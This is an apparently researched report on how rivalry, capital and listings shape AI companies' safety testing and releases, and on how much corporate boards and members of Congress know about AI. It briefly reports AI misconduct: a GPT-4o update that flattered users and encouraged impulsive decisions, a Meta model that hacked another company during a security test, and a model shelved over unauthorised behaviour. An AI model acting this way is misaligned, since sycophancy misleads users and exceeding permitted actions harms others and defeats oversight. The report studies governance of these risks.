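Critics and OpenAI agree that GPT-4o's testing had to fit its release date. They disagree about whether a week of testing was enough, and nobody has shown that a longer test would have found a danger. Many of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a wider pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February and so could not have seen the GPT-4o tests.

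Outsiders had to wait for the details. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) carries the date August 8, which is 87 days after the launch.

### Shorter tests and late system cards in 2025

GPT-4o may not have been a one-off. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeats the same report, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The report relies largely on unnamed people.

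Shorter testing isn't always worse. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its testing faster, and a modest update shouldn't need as long as GPT-4, a new generation of model. Still, the drop from six months to less than a week is very large, and testers have more to look for in more capable models. City AM linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI was still private, so this case also points to rivalry rather than quarterly results as the source of the pressure.

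Several models released that year also had no safety report at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. It had called the first release "experimental", much as it had called Bard an experiment. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

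These gaps don't prove that tests were rushed, because a developer can finish its tests before launch and write them up afterwards. But when a card came late, outsiders couldn't tell on launch day whether the testing had been thorough or hasty, and Stein's model predicts that managers will cut corners under those conditions.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

One OpenAI mistake from April 2025 looks like short-termism, but no deadline or rival is known to have caused it. On April 24 and 25, the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

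The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

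OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches on testers' judgement, even when the measurements looked good. Its account is probably reliable about the sequence of events, since it embarrasses the company. The account is less useful for judging motive, because OpenAI had little reason to disclose that anyone had been in a hurry. On this evidence, the case supports none of the three pressures. OpenAI relied on measurements of users' immediate approval over a vague warning about later harm.

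### The "code red" of December 2025

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI declared a "code red" over Google three years after Google had declared one over ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had topped industry rankings in November. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he also told them to delay other work, including advertising and AI agents. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

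Sun (2025) relayed a report by The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 up from later in December to December 9. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* states that some employees reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model.

OpenAI's executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3. They told reporters that the company was developing several releases at once and had worked on this one for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, pointed out that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have completed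 it before the memo. None of this contradicts The Verge's report, because a company can finish a model before its rival launches and still move up its release date.

None of these reports shows that OpenAI skipped a safety test for GPT-5.2. The employees who wanted more time may have wanted it to improve quality, and Simo said the model did better on nearly every dimension of safety, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reported a more specific worry, that OpenAI was again relying on user feedback after earlier versions had become too agreeable.

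The code red is strong evidence of rivalry and some evidence against quarterly pressure, since Altman postponed advertising, a new source of revenue, to catch up with Google. The need for capital may also have played a part. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, suggested that Altman feared losing the cash to pay for about $1.4 trillion of deals if ChatGPT became less popular. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it is plausible because investors fund OpenAI largely for its user base. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared.

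### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies have also made their rules for when they would stop depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) highlights another change in the revision, which is that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

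Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It had made that pledge in earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0, in force from February 24, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

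Anthropic's main reason was that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It also argued that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had become dangerous, and that a single company would struggle to build the strictest safeguards without help from governments and the rest of the industry.

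The new condition removes the commitment just when competition makes it hard to keep, though the argument about weaker developers is reasonable up to a point. The lead changes so often that few developers will ever be sure they have a significant one. This policy change is the clearest case of rivalry changing a company's safety rules, because the evidence is the company's own published policy and not a leak.

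Anthropic similarly told investors in its autumn prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. They also noted that Anthropic had released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

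### Releases that companies delayed or limited

Developers have sometimes held back models when a launch would have brought in money. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems first. The company gave up some sales, at least for a while. But a restricted release can still bring in paying customers, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell widely is also good publicity for it.

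In August, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a fear that hackers would outrun human defenders. This delay also ended in a limited release. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI kept the full capability for a small group of testers. The episode shows that a developer will accept a delay of a few weeks and some limits on the product. The delay came just after the Hugging Face hack, when a careless launch would have hurt the company's reputation more than usual.

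GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counter-example, because OpenAI shelved its planned release in response to its own tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to September 28 and attributes it to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised about unauthorised behaviour. The model had done poorly in safety evaluations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had launch dates on September 22 and 28, so rivalry does not always decide whether a company releases a model.

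Meta's delay is harder to assess. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing at the time that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to mention the delay. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. Because Meta reports earnings every quarter, the delay is some evidence against the claim that quarterly reporting leads companies to release models sooner. But Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so a late model costs it much less in the current quarter than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

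Three of these four decisions came in the months after the security incidents of summer 2026, and those incidents probably explain much of the caution. Money may explain some of it too. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the $122 billion raised in March "gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She was talking about when to go public, but a company with that much cash can also more easily afford to shelve a model.

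OpenAI's leaders seem to believe that a listing would limit their choices. When OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, it said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", but didn't say which plans. By September, Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026 and given the work needed on safety and alignment as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). His explanation supports the idea that going public adds pressure, although a chief executive who postpones a listing will naturally prefer a flattering reason.

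### Anthropic's delay after its listing

Anthropic provided the first direct evidence of how a stock market listing affects a company. On November 19, its first day of trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he added that the listing had strengthened Anthropic's finances and therefore its resolve.

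Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if he was not satisfied by then. Reports differ on whether Anthropic also paused releases. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, describes only a delay in training. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei had written of "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches.

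Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

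The delay is strong evidence against a simple version of the rivalry argument. Anthropic acted alone, without the industry-wide agreement that Mowshowitz had understood it to require, and its old pledge no longer obliged it to wait. It is unclear whether Anthropic will keep waiting if a rival pulls ahead.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement, even as it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies. Investors did not seem to mind the pause, which suggests that the stock market does not always punish caution. Some investors may think that a safer company will eventually grow faster. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, had told the Los Angeles Times in September that "model misbehavior" raised doubts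 about whether AI companies could scale.

But one day's trading is weak evidence. The shares had been volatile since the listing, with the company's value falling from about $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion, and other news could have moved them. Amodei's delay is also a poor test of Stein's theory because it was publicly announced and widely reported. The theory concerns spending that investors can't see, such as an extra week of testing that a company could cut without it making the news.

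Investors still know little about that less visible work. Wang and Soni found no figure in the prospectus for Anthropic's spending on safety research. The company had said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged to investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

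The timing fits the capital explanation best. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private placement with six technology companies, as The Tech Portal reported, and a company can most easily delay a release just after raising money. Waiting may become harder later, because Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A delay in 2028, with large computing bills due and no recent share sale, would be a much harder test of Amodei's promise.

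### Why quarterly pressure is hard to find

Most of the leaks to journalists came from researchers and safety staff, who see launch deadlines but rarely sales forecasts. This may partly explain the lack of evidence for quarterly pressure. None of the accounts above is sworn testimony, and none compares a company's revenue targets with its test schedule.

Launch dates alone don't show whether short-term pressure changed a release either. Anthropic's launches on September 22 and 28 fell in the last nine days of the third quarter, but other explanations fit those dates at least as well as a rush to meet a target. Customers pay for Anthropic's models as they use them, so a model launched on September 28 had only three days to bring in revenue before the quarter closed, and a manager who wanted to improve third-quarter revenue would have launched in July. Another possible explanation for the timing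 is the prospectus, which investors were reading that same week.

Quarterly targets would push developers that sell subscriptions or charge by use to make every launch earlier, rather than bunch launches at the end of the quarter. To outsiders, this looks the same as racing a competitor. A case in which a company hurried when no rival was close would help distinguish the two.

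## What do company boards know about the AI systems they oversee?

A company's directors can ask for its revenue forecasts and test schedules, so they can tell better than outsiders whether managers rushed a launch. But directors get most of their information from those managers.

OpenAI's management briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests of major models. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to go ahead with a model. Before proceeding, they sent the board their decision, a report on the model's capabilities, and any feedback from staff or outsiders. Under both procedures, directors rely on material prepared by people who answer to the chief executive.

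Boards of large American companies typically hold seven or eight meetings a year, with committee meetings in between. Protiviti and BoardProspects' *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) covers companies in general, and an AI developer's board can hardly avoid discussing AI. But its directors have less and less time to consider each model. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles "have come down greatly", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He also put the safety teams under an executive who runs research. Chen said this would involve safety staff earlier in launch decisions, but it also means their warnings pass through someone responsible for building the models.

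### What Delaware law requires directors to find out

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, named after the 1996 case *Caremark*, directors can be liable if they fail to set up a system that reports important risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In either case, a court must find bad faith, such as conscious disregard of a known risk, and not just carelessness (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but this protection doesn't cover oversight failures, because Delaware treats them as disloyalty (The D&O Diary, *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, 2026).

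Courts ask more of directors when a risk is "mission critical". In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. According to Thompson Coburn's *Why Mission-Critical Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors*, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. The shareholder who sued had obtained company records, including board minutes. Anthropic's public shareholders can now demand such records too, if they show a proper purpose.

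Delaware courts have given no clear test for what counts as mission critical, according to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. Safety presumably qualifies for a company that warns investors its product could be catastrophic. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

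Boeing's directors have faced such claims twice. The suit that followed the 737 MAX crashes got past the first stage and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, alleging that directors had ignored dozens of red flags. The court dismissed that case on August 13, 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, the board had set up robust reporting mechanisms and exercised business judgment. Some claims do survive, including one from September 2025 that Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes.

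The door-plug ruling suggests that the duty requires little technical understanding. A board complies if bad news can reach it and it doesn't deliberately look away. Directors who receive a summary of a hacking test, misunderstand it and let the launch go ahead probably haven't broken the law. Directors owe this duty to the company, so harm to strangers matters only as far as it also hurts the company. A company with an excellent reporting system could still harm other people by polluting a river, as the factory owner does in Roe's example.

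### How OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI's board was unusually free from commercial pressure in 2022 and 2023. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the commercial business, and its job was to put a public mission ahead of investors' interests. By November 2023 it had six members, three of whom worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

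In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that nobody had told the board in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She also said that Altman had concealed his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund and had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

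Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner later gave the same account of the ChatGPT launch in testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed". Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch.

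Altman said in 2024 that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a family of models that developers could already use, and its popularity surprised the company. Management may therefore have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board. If so, it was deciding alone which launches the board needed to hear about, and it misjudged the most important one in the company's history.

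### The disputed safety review and Altman's dismissal

A dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is potentially more serious because it concerns a safety check. A panel called the Deployment Safety Board reviewed OpenAI's models before release. That autumn, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In one section, he alleged that Altman had misrepresented what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the panel's review. At the trial, Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

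In the October 2025 deposition reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel's required review. He had relied on Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and had never asked Kwon. At the time he had thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". Sutskever was one of the best-known AI researchers in the world and worked at the company every day, yet he could not say whether the review had happened.

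On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman. They had told almost nobody beforehand because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. More than 95 per cent of employees called for his return, and he was back within five days. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the new board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Toner thought many employees feared missing out on money from an upcoming share sale, or facing retaliation if Altman stayed in power.

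Sutskever testified that the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced "in board matters". He had not talked often with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and he recalled no discussion among directors about interviewing the potential witnesses named in his memo. So even when the board suspected its main source of information was unreliable, it did little to check the accusations with people who had direct knowledge.

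OpenAI's reply relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, said the firm had concluded that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. He and another new director, Lawrence Summers, wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in months of near-daily contact. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached its conclusion. The conclusion is also compatible with Toner's account that the directors acted when they could no longer believe Altman, because a board can lose its ability to judge safety without having found an unsafe product.

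### What the Musk lawsuit added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath about events that people had known mainly from interviews and leaks. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, said the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also identifies GPT-4's deployment in India as a red flag for the board.

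OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit an attempt to weaken a competitor of his own AI company. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk had quit after the other founders refused to give him control. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

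The testimony is good evidence that several directors felt badly informed. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission and a verdict for either side would not establish whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman was an early member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed on a new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

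The committee is part of the OpenAI foundation's board. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, it can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But the committee has to learn of a problem before it can use these powers.

There is no public record of the committee stopping or delaying a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter about this in 2025, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of the committee's work. OpenAI's known pauses in 2026 came from management. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee approves everything or persuades managers to fix problems before they set a launch date, because they would never hear about those fixes.

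Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, joined the committee in September 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that, a day after joining the foundation's board, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He has the knowledge to challenge a test result and seems willing to disagree with management, but he is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group.

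Directors can also hear from employees directly. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had written to its board and safety committees, asking the company to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to write to the board.

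### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences releases only indirectly, through its power to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public, and the trust is meant to fill that gap. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and hope the new board acted in time. That would be slow at a company that sometimes launches models less than a week apart.

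The trust's majority on the board may also be weaker than it looks. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that this director can't join or leave without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is to sit on that committee.

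The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In May 2025 it chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). But the trust isn't publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release, and Dario Amodei presented the November 2026 delay as his own decision.

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan comes from an industry in which a failed safety trial can end a product, and that experience may help him question managers about test results.

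### What surveys of directors measure

Nobody appears to have published a test of what directors at AI developers know. The available surveys cover companies in general, most of which buy AI rather than build it, and rely on respondents' ratings of themselves or their colleagues. The sponsors often sell advice or software to boards, so they gain if boards feel unprepared.

The consulting firm BCG surveyed 625 chief executives and directors for *Split Decisions* (2026). It asked directors, "How would you assess the level of AI understanding in your current board position?" Seventy-five per cent of them rated themselves level with or ahead of their peers. Nearly 40 per cent of chief executives said that boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy.

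*AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (Axios, 2026) reports a more pessimistic figure, with 66 per cent of directors saying their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI. Axios credits McKinsey, but the figure matches one that Deloitte published in 2025 from a survey of nearly 700 directors and executives. The figure doesn't contradict BCG's result, because a director can know very little about AI and still keep up with peers who know no more.

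In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 27 per cent of respondents chose directors' limited knowledge of AI when asked where AI had harmed board effectiveness. OnBoard sells software for board meetings, and the survey's 531 respondents included executives and administrators as well as directors.

Other surveys measure directors' use of AI, which is easier to count than their understanding of it. Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute, part of a company that sells board software, surveyed 104 directors of American public companies. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months. Using a chatbot to summarise board papers teaches a director something about chatbots, but not whether a new model can hack into a bank's systems.

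### Why an "AI expert" on the board shows little

Axios also reports that 13 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, have at least one director with AI expertise. *94% companies will keep spending on AI even when it fails*, a forum post, relays a Conference Board estimate that the pool of AI experts on S&P 500 boards grew from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent. If that is a share of directors, there are roughly three experts for every ten boards, so up to 30 per cent of companies could have one. The 13 per cent figure may be lower because a few boards have several experts each, or because researchers define an expert differently. There is no official definition, so the label could cover both someone who once ran a software business and someone who studies how models deceive their testers.

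Even a director who is an expert in AI would need to know the details of a particular system to judge whether to release it, including how long the testers had, which version they tested and what they didn't test. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so an expert who read only the test results would have seen no sign of the problem. Directors would also need to update this knowledge with each new model.

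Directors can ask some of the most useful questions without technical training. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer said he didn't need to, and he was right on this point, because a director could find out whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review just by asking the review panel.

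## How much do members of Congress and their staff know about AI?

Members of Congress, like corporate directors, can ask whether a company reviewed a model before launch, but they may need technical knowledge to judge the answer. Many legislators say they don't use AI, and critics see this as a sign that they can't evaluate it.

Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, reported for Axios that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors, several of them in senior committee posts, did not use AI or rarely had. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". James Risch, who chairs Foreign Relations, said he did not personally use it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, did not think he ever had. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on Appropriations,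 said she needed a "primer on AI".

The interviews can't show how common these answers are, because they weren't a random sample and Congress has 535 voting members. The seniority of the people who gave them matters more than their number, because committee chairs largely decide which hearings take place and which bills advance.

Some answers also depended on what the person counted as AI. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said the only AI he used was the text that appears when he searches Google, and Senator Tim Kaine knew only a tool that summarised his emails, often wrongly. Members may also put their names to AI-written text without knowing it. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through AI-detection software and estimated that AI had largely written about 3 per cent of floor speeches and 26 per cent of the written remarks that members add to the record. These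 estimates come from a blog post, and Decker withdrew a separate finding about staff after discovering an error. But according to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026), researchers who ran similar software on motions in the British Parliament also found growing use of AI, which none of the members involved had openly disclosed.

### Can members regulate what they don't use?

Pallone replied to Axios through a spokesperson, "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." In NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry policy group Chamber of Progress, answered that nobody thinks heroin has an upside worth preserving. He expected a lawmaker who knew only the harms of AI to write a bill that was "all brakes and no steering wheel".

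Pallone is right in principle. FDA reviewers assess drugs by reading trial results, not by taking the drugs. Congress doesn't receive comparable evidence on each frontier model, so a chatbot may be the only AI system that a member can examine personally. But a chatbot is a poor guide to the most serious risks, because its developer may restrict the most dangerous abilities in the public version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Kovacevich's argument is stronger on benefits, which members can see through ordinary use.

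Legislators can use AI without knowing how to regulate it. Most of the 40 Ohio state legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March used AI in their work, but Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes continuing confusion over what the rules should be and who should set them.

A few members know the subject well. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier models. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies. Age doesn't fully explain who avoids AI. Representative Bobby Scott, who is 79, told Axios he used it "every day", while House Speaker Mike Johnson, who is 54, said in late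 2025 that he didn't think he ever had.

Obernolte doesn't think most members need a degree like his. He told the Associated Press in 2024 that lawmakers regularly vote on complicated legal, financial, health and scientific subjects, and that his colleagues were taking AI seriously. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the companies that Congress might regulate hold most of the facts about AI. With Medicare, the government's health insurance programme for older people, Congress can ask the agency that runs it how it works.

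### What surveys of legislators measure

Researchers and journalists have asked legislators to rate their own knowledge of AI, but nobody seems to have published a test of what members of Congress know. Such a test would need questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether any federal agency can block the release of a model or what a compute threshold measures.

Raasch (2023), reporting for Fox News, asked a handful of members of Congress to rate their own understanding of AI out of ten. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5 and Representative Nancy Mace "eight or nine". Representative Ted Lieu, who studied computer science, chose five and said there was a lot he didn't know. The scores may reflect confidence as much as knowledge, since people who have studied a subject have a better idea of how much there is to learn.

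The largest relevant survey covers local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Fifty-two per cent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 per cent felt adequately informed. Most also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to prepare. The results are a weak guide to Congress because its members have more reason to learn about AI and more staff to teach them, and because the data are old.

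Members and staff of foreign parliaments have also rated their own understanding of AI, though without being tested on it. In May 2023, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 23 per cent of 108 British MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff to help plan their training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that 59 per cent of respondents indicated an understanding of AI's ethical issues and 47 per cent of its privacy issues, while 92 per cent wanted continuous training.

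Many members of Congress and their staff may know little about AI, and some members readily admit that they do, but nobody has measured how much they know. Without a baseline, it is also hard to say whether briefings and courses have helped.

### What staff use and what they lack

Members rely on aides to read bills, find witnesses and draft questions. More than half of congressional aides use AI at work "regularly" or "sometimes", according to HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in 2025, and staff are using about half of them.

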